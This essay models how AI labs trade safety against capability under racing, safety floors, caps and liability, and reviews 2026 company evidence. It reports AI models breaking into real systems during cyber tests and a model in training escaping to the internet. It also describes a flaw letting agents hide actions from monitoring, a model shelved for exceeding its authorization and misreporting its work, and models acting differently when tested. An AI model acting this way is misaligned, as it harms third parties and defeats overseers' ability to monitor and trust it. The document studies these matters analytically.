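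Pacing also depends on how soon each firm finds out that the other has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which a rival can't see it. With a discount rate of 3, g = 0.6 and λ = 0.6, firms can keep pacing if the delay is at most 0.28 units of time. If a safety advance lowers λ to 0.45, that limit falls to 0.06. Firms would then need to watch each other more closely to keep pacing, for example by letting outside evaluators see their internal models.

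### How much of the gain do racing labs give back?

Gan gives a numerical example of a partial response. In the three-lab scenario described earlier, each lab devotes 5% of its computing to safety and chooses how much to devote to making its models more capable. At the start, the labs choose 50% and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan then varies how much the labs learn from each month of safety research.

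| Learning from safety research | Risk if labs stay at 50% | Share of computing labs choose | Risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the original | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| Original | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% |

When research becomes more productive, the labs speed up and lose 26% to 34% of the safety gain, but risk still falls in every row of the table.

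Below the original level, the labs react the other way. Raising productivity from 0.75 times the original level to the original level makes them slow down, from the maximum of 95% to 50%. A lab slows down if waiting another month removes enough danger. When research is unproductive, labs learn too little in a month to remove much danger. As research improves, each month removes more. But once research is very productive, little danger is left to remove, so waiting becomes less worthwhile again.

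Rivalry raises the reduction in danger that a lab needs before it will wait a month. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, waiting a month would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the accumulated danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points. Waiting also reduces its chance of winning, which adds another 7.5 points. The lab therefore waits only if a month lowers the danger by at least about 8.3 points.

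A lab that slows down alone achieves little. If one lab cuts its research to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that set this pace for every lab would lower the risk to about 6%. Gan finds that labs would also slow to this pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead of the others. In practice, labs delay releases and keep some work private.

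Gan chose the inputs to match a scenario, so the 26–34% range isn't an estimate for real companies. Each lab in the model keeps a constant pace and a fixed amount of safety work, so none can respond to an advance by cutting its safety research.

### Which assumptions make the models disagree?

The rule for deciding who wins can reverse the effect of an advance. In the small contest, only the ratio of the firms' performance matters. Suppose instead that only the difference matters, so that a performance lead of 0.1 multiplies a firm's odds against its rival by 1.35 whether both perform well or both perform poorly. Two firms on the frontier p = 1 − s then choose s = 0.67, as before. But the cheaper-performance shift now lowers s to 0.53, because giving up 0.1 of safety gains a lead of 0.125 instead of 0.1. The cheaper-safety shift still raises s to 0.83.

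This helps explain Modeling Cooperation's caveat that an advance raises total risk only under a restrictive formula for deciding the winner. Armstrong and colleagues' model also compares differences, but a shift that makes performance easier to achieve widens the gaps between the teams' capabilities and increases the reward for taking risks by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

Rules also differ in how much a small lead matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. If each firm's chance of winning the small contest is proportional to the square of its performance, two firms choose s = 0.5 instead of 0.67, and with the fourth power they choose 0.33. The shift that reduces the performance lost to safety still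 raises each of these values by a quarter, so making a small lead matter more lowers safety but doesn't change the percentage by which the shift raises it.

The response to a safety advance also depends on whether better systems make the prize larger. Below the ceiling, a single developer with a positive fallback value, k, becomes less safe as safety work proceeds. Rivals competing for a fixed prize do not become less safe, because an advance doesn't increase what they stand to gain. For example, if two firms with k = 1 compete for a prize of 1 under the formula s = e^(−p/S), they choose s = 0.85 at every S below the ceiling.

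If the prize is instead worth as much as the winner's performance, a safety advance again leads firms to choose less safety. With no performance ceiling, raising S from 4 to 8 lowers the two firms' safety from 0.37 to 0.29, compared with a drop from 0.47 to 0.42 for a single developer with the same k. So rivalry can remove the harmful response or strengthen it, depending on the prize. A fixed prize suits a contest for a market whose size doesn't depend on how good the systems are. More capable AI can probably do more kinds of paid work, which makes a growing prize more realistic for AI companies, at least until they approach the performance ceiling.

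## How do safety floors and performance caps divide the gain from a safety advance?

A rule can determine whether a safety advance makes systems safer or more capable. Suppose safety s and performance p trade off along the straight frontier p = 1 − s. A developer that maximizes expected value, s × p, chooses s = 0.5. A regulator that wants s = 0.7 can set a safety floor, which bans systems with s below 0.7, or a performance cap, which bans systems with p above 0.3. Under either rule, the developer chooses s = 0.7 and p = 0.3.

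Suppose a safety advance reduces the performance lost per unit of safety, moving the frontier to p = 1 − 0.8s. Under the floor, the developer stays at s = 0.7 and raises p to 0.44, so all the gain becomes performance. Under the cap, the developer stays at p = 0.3 and raises s to 0.875, so all the gain becomes safety.

| Performance given up per unit of safety | No rule | Floor (s at least 0.7) | Cap (p at most 0.3) |
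|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = 0.50, p = 0.50 | s = 0.70, p = 0.30 | s = 0.70, p = 0.30 |
| 0.8 | s = 0.625, p = 0.50 | s = 0.70, p = 0.44 | s = 0.875, p = 0.30 |
| 0.6 | s = 0.83, p = 0.50 | s = 0.83, p = 0.50 | s = 1, p = 0.30 |

In the last row, the floor no longer affects the developer's choice. If each unit of safety reduces performance by a, an unregulated developer chooses s = 1/(2a), which exceeds the floor of 0.7 once a falls below about 0.71. A shift that makes performance easier to achieve never has this effect, because an unregulated developer would still choose s = 0.5.

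Before the advance, each rule lowers performance by 0.2 compared with no rule. At a = 0.8, the floor lowers it by only 0.06, while the cap still lowers it by 0.2. At a = 0.6, the floor no longer lowers performance, but the cap holds it at p = 0.3 even though a completely safe system could reach p = 0.4.

### Which rule is better for the public?

A safety advance can also make a floor start to affect a developer's choice. In Trammell's model with a performance ceiling of 4, a developer with a fallback value of 1 chooses safety of s = 0.61 when safety work S is 2. As S rises, the developer at first chooses less safety, then returns to 0.61 at S = 8. A floor of 0.61 therefore changes the developer's choice only when S is between 2 and 8.

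The next table shows the public's expected payoff under this floor and under a cap of p = 1, which also has no effect at S = 2. The fallback value is still 5.

| Safety work S | No rule | Floor (s at least 0.61) | Cap (p at most 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 4.04 | 4.55 | 4.91 |
| 10 | 6.03 | 6.03 | 5.43 |
| 40 | 8.14 | 8.14 | 5.85 |

The cap is best for the public at S = 5, when the developer would otherwise use the safety work to take more risk. By S = 10, it's worse than no rule, because it holds back systems that have become fairly safe. A regulator could start with a cap and later replace it with a floor, but it would have to judge when to switch.

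A cap also protects better against mistakes about safety. Suppose everyone believes that a new technique has moved the frontier from p = 1 − s to p = 1 − 0.8s, but the technique doesn't work. Under the floor of 0.7, the developer builds a system with p = 0.44, whose true safety is 0.56. Under the cap of 0.3, true safety stays at 0.7. But a cap requires the regulator to measure performance, and a test score or a limit on computing may be a poor measure of the value a developer gets from its system.

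### Company policies as floors

AI companies also set rules for themselves. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

A fixed limit on risk works as a safety floor, so better safeguards let a company release more capable models at the same risk. Suppose a company tolerates a 1% risk. If its safeguards remove 90% of the danger, it can release a model that would carry a 10% risk without them. If better safeguards remove 95%, half as much of the danger gets through, so the company can release a model that would carry a 20% risk without safeguards and still face a 1% risk.

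It's hard to tell how high OpenAI's floor is. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced "stronger requirements" for minimizing risks. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". If a company decides case by case how much assurance is enough, it can lower the floor without changing the policy.

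The floor can also depend on rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". After updating its policy, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The least careful company could then lower the floor for others.

OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's later description of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still fits the reading of the framework as a safety floor. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for its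 capabilities and access. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access, which looks more like a performance cap. But it bases this restriction on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so progress in those areas could lead OpenAI to relax it.

Anthropic used to have a clearer safety floor. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is only partly a floor of this kind. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set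 the pace.

For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards "equally or more robust" over time. This is a floor on safeguards, which doesn't necessarily hold risk constant, because a more capable model can be more dangerous behind the same safeguards. (Anthropic also expects to keep meeting its industry-wide standard for these weapons, but doesn't guarantee it.)

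Anthropic publishes reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Weighing benefits against risks lets a company accept more risk from a more valuable system, which a safety floor doesn't allow. Suppose a company deploys a system whenever the public would be at least as well off as with no deployment. If the public's fallback value is 5, a system with p = 1 needs s of at least 0.83, while one with p = 4 needs only 0.56.

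Anthropic keeps a safety floor that applies when it is clearly ahead. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may also pause in other circumstances, though it does not promise to.

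### How a weak floor can lower safety

Regulation often has to cover more than one developer of the same system. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. In the model, safety is a level that can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

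The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. The generalist builds the system, and the specialist decides whether to adapt it and how much safety to add. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay for safer systems. The generalist's cost is the square of the safety it provides, and the specialist's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without regulation, so the final level is 0.50. The next table shows the results under different floors if the split stays equal.

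| Floor | Safety from generalist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for specialist only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for generalist, 1 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a floor of 0.49, the generalist can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must bring the system up to 0.49 to sell it and still makes a tiny profit by doing so. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves its whole safety cost. With a floor of 0.30, providing no safety would lose the generalist too much revenue, so it behaves as before.

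In this example, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 lower safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, such a range exists whenever both companies get part of the revenue and only the specialist faces a floor. Floors that lower safety are always below the level of safety the companies would reach without regulation.

When the companies can renegotiate the split, a floor of 0.49 has the same effect on final safety, but the generalist takes 88% of the revenue and the specialist only breaks even. In another example, which has three specialists and includes performance as well as safety, a floor for specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three markets. Adding a floor for the generalist prevents this.

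Suitable safety floors for both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row of the table. Each would gain if the other provided more safety, but without regulation the specialist can't credibly promise to provide it, because it earns more by adding less safety once the generalist has built the system. The floors make the promise credible, which gives companies a reason to ask for regulation.

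The harmful effect can occur only if the generalist provides some safety voluntarily. As with alignment windfalls, that's more likely for problems that customers notice than for catastrophic risk. If customers pay nothing for safety, neither company in the model provides any without regulation, so a floor has no voluntary safety to displace.

### A limit on danger with a limit on delay

A regulator may want to promise both that AI will be safe and that safety measures won't delay it too long. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

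The model follows a lab from when its AI can fully automate software engineering until the AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and, in the main scenario, carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The regulator limits the risk at any time to about 4.8% a month across three companies. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival might otherwise catch up.

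Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, before counting the danger of developing it. The lab therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If it devotes all its computing to safety, this takes 17.2 months at the scenario's assumed productivity. The lab has at most 30 months, so it cannot keep both promises under any policy if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed.

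Gan then describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. The lab spends its first year only on safety research. Its computing quadruples in that time, so it can repeat its original development path a year late with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed value.

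| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Plan | Risk if productivity is at that level | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 of the assumed value | 12 months of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| The assumed value | 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

The second plan is the cheapest of its kind that satisfies both promises at the assumed productivity. Under a safety floor, customers get the whole gain from the improvement in safety research, and the risk stays at 8%, as in the first row. If the regulator kept the 12-month plan, the higher productivity would reduce the risk to 2%, but customers would still lose 13% of the value of their services.

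Gan also considers rules that fix how a lab divides its computing. These rules also fix when systems are developed, so more productive safety research lowers the risk without bringing systems forward, as under a performance cap. Under a limit on danger, more productive safety research brings systems forward instead of lowering the risk. In Gan's simulations, the lab must run 25 months late to stay within the limit if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive.

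Fixed shares can also increase risk. In the scenario, a rule that slows development by moving computing to safety and customers raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models without learning how to make them safer.

Even a strict monthly limit on risk gives only a weak guarantee over a long period. A lab that stayed at the limit for 30 months would have a 77% risk of catastrophe. Gan's plans carry a much lower total risk because their monthly risk is far below the limit for most of that time.

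The results also assume that outsiders can measure the danger and that early safety research still works on stronger models. If that research loses half its value as models get stronger, the first plan fails at the assumed productivity. As in Gan's model of racing labs, the percentages depend on a scenario, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Making developers pay for a catastrophe

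Liability makes a developer pay for harm but does not ban particular systems. A developer that must pay L after a catastrophe maximizes s × p − (1 − s) × L. This equals s × (p + L) − L, so L affects the developer's choice in the same way as a fallback value.

On the original frontier, p = 1 − s, a liability of 0.4 leads the developer to the same starting point as the floor and the cap.

| Rule | Before any advance | After cheaper-safety shift | After cheaper-performance shift |
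|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.7 | s = 0.70, p = 0.30 | s = 0.70, p = 0.44 | s = 0.70, p = 0.375 |
| Cap of 0.3 | s = 0.70, p = 0.30 | s = 0.875, p = 0.30 | s = 0.76, p = 0.30 |
| Liability of 0.4 | s = 0.70, p = 0.30 | s = 0.875, p = 0.30 | s = 0.66, p = 0.425 |

Liability has the same effect as the cap after the shift that makes safety easier to achieve. After the shift that makes performance easier to achieve, safety falls to 0.66 under liability, because the developer now has more to gain from performance and its liability hasn't changed.

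The main argument for liability is that the regulator only needs to set L at the harm to other people. It doesn't need to know the frontier, because the developer, which knows its own technology better, can work out how much safety is worthwhile. With L set this way, a fall in safety after an advance may be a good trade for the public as well as the developer.

This argument is weakest for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so if it has assets of 0.4 and a catastrophe would do harm worth 5, it behaves as if L were 0.4. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. After a severe enough catastrophe, there may be no court left to enforce payment. The effect of liability also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is half as likely as it is will underestimate its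 expected liability by half.

### Floors that rise with technique

A regulator can instead raise the floor whenever techniques improve. After the shift that reduces the performance lost per unit of safety, a floor of 0.875 would turn the whole gain into safety, as a cap does. A floor halfway between 0.7 and 0.875 would divide the gain, giving s ≈ 0.79 and p = 0.37.

Raising the floor after an advance can also keep the floor from reducing safety. Suppose the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model faces a floor of 0.8, which raises final safety from 0.5 to 0.8. An advance then halves both companies' safety costs. Without the floor, they would now reach a safety level of 1. With it, the generalist provides nothing and the specialist stops at 0.8. To prevent this loss, the regulator would have to raise the specialist's floor to at least 1 or set a floor for the generalist as well.

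However, a rising floor can discourage developers from finding or revealing better techniques. With the floor fixed at 0.7, the cheaper-safety shift raises a developer's expected value from 0.21 to 0.308. If the regulator responds by raising the floor to 0.875, expected value rises only to about 0.26, so the developer might hide the technique to keep the lower floor. But a company that can tell the regulator what is possible without sharing the method might want to reveal the advance, because rivals still on the original frontier would have to lower p from 0.3 to 0.125 to meet the new floor.

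The regulator also has to know how much safety developers can achieve. If it relies on a technique that works only on weak systems, it may set a floor that developers of stronger systems can meet only by giving up nearly all performance. It could reduce this risk by waiting for independent tests, or by paying developers for techniques that others can use. But while it waits to raise the floor, developers can use the safety advance to increase performance instead.

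Anthropic applies a voluntary version to its own safety work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to raise its standards over time, and the company tries not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. But it describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and many of them concern safeguards and research projects rather than a level of risk.

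## Do AI developers behave as these models assume?

Most models in earlier sections assume that developers choose efficient points, meaning they never pass up safety they could have without losing performance. Many also predict that developers will use part of any safety advance to build more capable systems or release them more widely. Events at AI companies in 2026 provide some evidence on both the assumption and the prediction, though much of it comes from the companies themselves.

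### Do companies choose the most effective safety measures?

Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that whether a company behaves as these models assume depends on whom it is trying to satisfy. Safety-minded employees who can threaten to quit will ask for the measures that reduce risk the most for the usefulness the company is willing to give up, and because they work there, they can check whether it follows through. Regulators, the public and less informed staff may want other things. A company trying to satisfy them will do so with the least loss of usefulness, which may not make its systems as safe as they could be for the same loss.

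For example, suppose outsiders stop criticizing a company once it earns 10 points of approval, and the company can choose from three measures.

| Measure | Performance lost | Risk removed | Approval earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring internal tests | 1% | 40% | 1 |
| Publishing outside reviews | 1% | 10% | 4 |
| Refusing more requests | 2% | 5% | 6 |

If the effects simply add up, the company can earn 10 points with the smallest loss of performance by publishing reviews and refusing more requests. This lowers performance by 3% and removes 15% of the risk. Monitoring and reviews together would lower performance by only 2% and remove 50% of the risk, so the company is well inside the frontier.

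Now suppose researchers halve the performance lost to monitoring. The frontier moves outward, but the company still doesn't monitor its tests, because monitoring earns so little approval. If outsiders also find a way to verify the monitoring, so that it earns 4 points, the company will replace the reviews with monitoring and remove 45% of the risk. Shlegeris therefore recommends paying more attention to techniques that outsiders can check. This is one reason he favors AI control, which he thinks outsiders can evaluate more reliably than alignment.

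A law limiting the yearly risk of an AI takeover would restore efficiency, because companies could meet the limit in whatever way reduced usefulness least. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass one that works. He expects companies to impose a takeover risk of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks that governments that believed this would take much more drastic action. If a regulator certified that a company met some low limit, he would suspect that the risk assessment was wrong.

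Measures that satisfy outsiders can still make systems safer. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four organizations extensive access to its models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the agreement to political pressure, and OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under an accord with the White House. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had tried out such a review earlier that year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

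### Mistakes in safety testing

Companies can also end up inside the frontier by accident. In July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had attacked real organizations. The models had gained access to the systems of three of those organizations.

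The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

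Anthropic had intended to seal these tests off from the internet, so the connection had no benefit for it. Closing it would have made the tests safer and no less informative. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also says that clearly telling the models which systems were off limits would probably have helped. These measures sound fairly easy. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April.

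Anthropic did face a trade-off when it decided to run the models without the monitoring and misuse filters that it adds to released models. It wanted to measure what the models could do by themselves, but it says that those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins.

OpenAI had also left a safety measure unused. According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had tools for detecting what a model intended to do. It hadn't applied them to the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in because it had underestimated the model. These tools had moved the frontier outward, but they didn't make this test safer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

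An accident doesn't prove that a company chose badly. Suppose a check would cost $1 million in delays and has a 1% chance of preventing an accident that would cost the company $50 million. If the company cares only about its own costs, it is right to skip the check, even if the accident then happens. OpenAI said its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and came at "great cost" (Fortune, 2026). It could probably have gained some of the extra safety with little sacrifice by using tools it already owned, but it had to give up a lot for the rest.

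The curvature of the frontier has little effect on mistakes like these. Nobody at Anthropic was weighing the open internet connection against anything else, so the tests would have been just as exposed whatever the frontier's shape. Curvature matters more for companies' deliberate decisions, such as how long to delay a model and who may use it.

### Were companies holding anything back in 2026?

Developers that show no restraint can't compensate for a safety advance by taking more risk. Trammell saw little restraint in 2024, but OpenAI showed some in 2026. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and for 11 days in the autumn, a total of about 7% of a year. It also cancelled the release of a model.

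OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", such as giving up on hard tasks. But it didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its authorization or for telling users what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

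On this account, OpenAI turned down a higher-performing model because it was less safe. However, a model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have given up less performance than it seems. It also had other reasons for caution. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was planned for the same week, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it may only have postponed some of the performance gain.

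The pauses in training have a similar range of explanations. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted a large training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

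Both times, OpenAI paused after discovering that its training was riskier than it had thought, added safeguards, and then went back to building more capable models. This could be risk compensation, in which a developer uses added safety to gain performance, but a company that only wanted to restore the level of safety it thought it already had would do the same. The evidence for risk compensation would be stronger if OpenAI had come back with faster or riskier training than it had planned before pausing. OpenAI also needed time to investigate, and it had customers and officials to reassure.

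OpenAI wants to make this sequence routine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company said in November that requiring evidence slows its releases but makes it more confident about going ahead.

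### Do companies use safer models to take more risk?

OpenAI's recent models have become both more capable and, in the company's own tests, better behaved. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, followed in November. The first two rows of the table come from *Path to Astra* and the other two from The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

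| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests in jailbreak tests | 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Tried to attack off-limits systems in tests | 56% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Broke the limits of its task in tests | About 5% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) | Under 1% (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| Score on ExploitGym, a hacking test | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) |

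Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attempt to misuse Astra is therefore less dangerous on average, unless a successful attempt does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as one with Sol. It might do that much harm, because Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. These figures therefore don't establish whether Astra, the later model, is safer overall.

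Some of the added danger may arise without developers choosing to accept more risk per system. OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore keep improving its safeguards and still see risk rise, even if the improvements didn't affect which models it built.

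OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders later and to make the safeguards interrupt legitimate work less often. This would fit a company that releases functions more widely as it grows more confident in its safeguards, but also one that had always planned to start with a few users and add more. The changes may not reduce safety either, since OpenAI may remove only false alarms, and defenders with access may fix flaws before attackers find them.

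Access to GPT-6 Cyber is following the same path. OpenAI gave it to selected customers on November 5 and planned to offer it within weeks to every approved customer in Daybreak Red, its access tier for advanced security work. That day, it also opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to the whole tier, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI may have seen less reason to restrict the older model once it had released a stronger one, regardless of whether safeguards had improved.

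The number of people who can use a model may matter more than how often it refuses. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that in tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. If one user in 10,000 made one harmful request of this kind, Sol would answer an average of 1.5 harmful requests with a million users. Cyber would answer about 0.1 with 1,000 users and 1.9 with 20,000. Vetting should make Cyber's users less likely to misuse it, but wider access could still cancel a large improvement in safety per user.

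Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a single model with different safeguards. If Anthropic released the model widely only because it had strong safeguards, the wider release added some risk. If it would have released the model just as widely anyway, the safeguards only reduced the risk. Outsiders can't observe what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. Selling two versions also makes ordinary commercial sense, because security researchers need help with tasks that a public version should refuse.

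OpenAI's leaders have proposed allowing more capable AI systems as safety improves. InfoCom reported in December 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that companies could adjust these limits as confidence in safety techniques grows. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It is evidence of what OpenAI wants, but it doesn't show how any company has responded to an advance in safety.

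### Drivers and racing drivers

Economists have looked for risk compensation on the roads. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had canceled out virtually all the benefit of car safety rules by driving more dangerously. A later reanalysis found many errors in his data, and most research since has found that people offset less than half of a safety gain by taking more risks. In Newfoundland, a seat-belt law raised belt use from 16% to 77%, but driving there changed much as it did in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. In American stock-car racing, however, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) found that drivers took more risks after safety improved. Taking risks can win a race but saves most commuters only a few minutes. AI developers that compete closely and are far from the performance ceiling may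 respond more like racing drivers.

### What would a real test need?

To measure risk compensation, we need to know what developers would have done without a safety advance. The best way to find out is to compare developers that receive an advance with others that don't. Suppose a new monitoring tool halves the risk from any model, and half of all developers get it. The table shows the average risk from the developers' deployed models on an arbitrary scale.

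| Developers | Risk before | Risk a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 10 | 12 |
| With the tool | 10 | 8 |

Without the tool, risk rises from 10 to 12 because models become more capable. If the developers with the tool had deployed the same models as the others, their risk would be 6. It is 8, so they gave back two points of a possible six-point reduction, or a third. Someone who studied only the developers with the tool would expect it to halve risk from 10 to 5. Seeing risk fall only to 8, they would wrongly conclude that developers had given back 60% of the reduction.

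The tool should be assigned to companies at random, because companies often adopt safety measures after accidents, when they are likely to become more careful anyway. For example, Goodfire, one of the four organizations working with OpenAI, will analyze OpenAI's models during training. If OpenAI's systems then become safer, it will be hard to tell how much Goodfire's work contributed, because OpenAI also changed much else after the incidents of 2026.

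There are also very few leading developers. If a lottery gives the tool to three out of six, the lottery has only 20 possible outcomes. The three with the tool would have a one in 20 chance of being the three fastest-growing developers by luck alone, so even that result would be weak evidence.

Competition also complicates the comparison. If developers with the tool speed up, their rivals may speed up to keep pace, which raises risk in the comparison group too. Suppose risk would have risen only to 11 if nobody had received the tool. Developers with the tool would then have had a risk of 5.5 if they hadn't changed their behavior. Their actual risk was 8, so they lost 2.5 points of a possible 5.5-point reduction, or 45% rather than a third.

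Evaluators also need to measure risk with capability held fixed. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't do this, because the model and its training changed together. With enough access, evaluators could run the same model with and without a new safeguard, and compare the old and new models under the same safeguard. This is easy when the safeguard is a separate monitoring program, but if developers build it into training, they would have to train a second copy of the model without it.

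Comparing capability between companies is hard too. InfoCom reports that OpenAI favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Risk is even harder to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to count. Evaluators would have to use substitutes, such as how often a model exceeds its authority. The Insider reports OpenAI's concern that models may recognize a test and behave differently. Evaluators would also have to record how many people can use each model and what it may do without approval.

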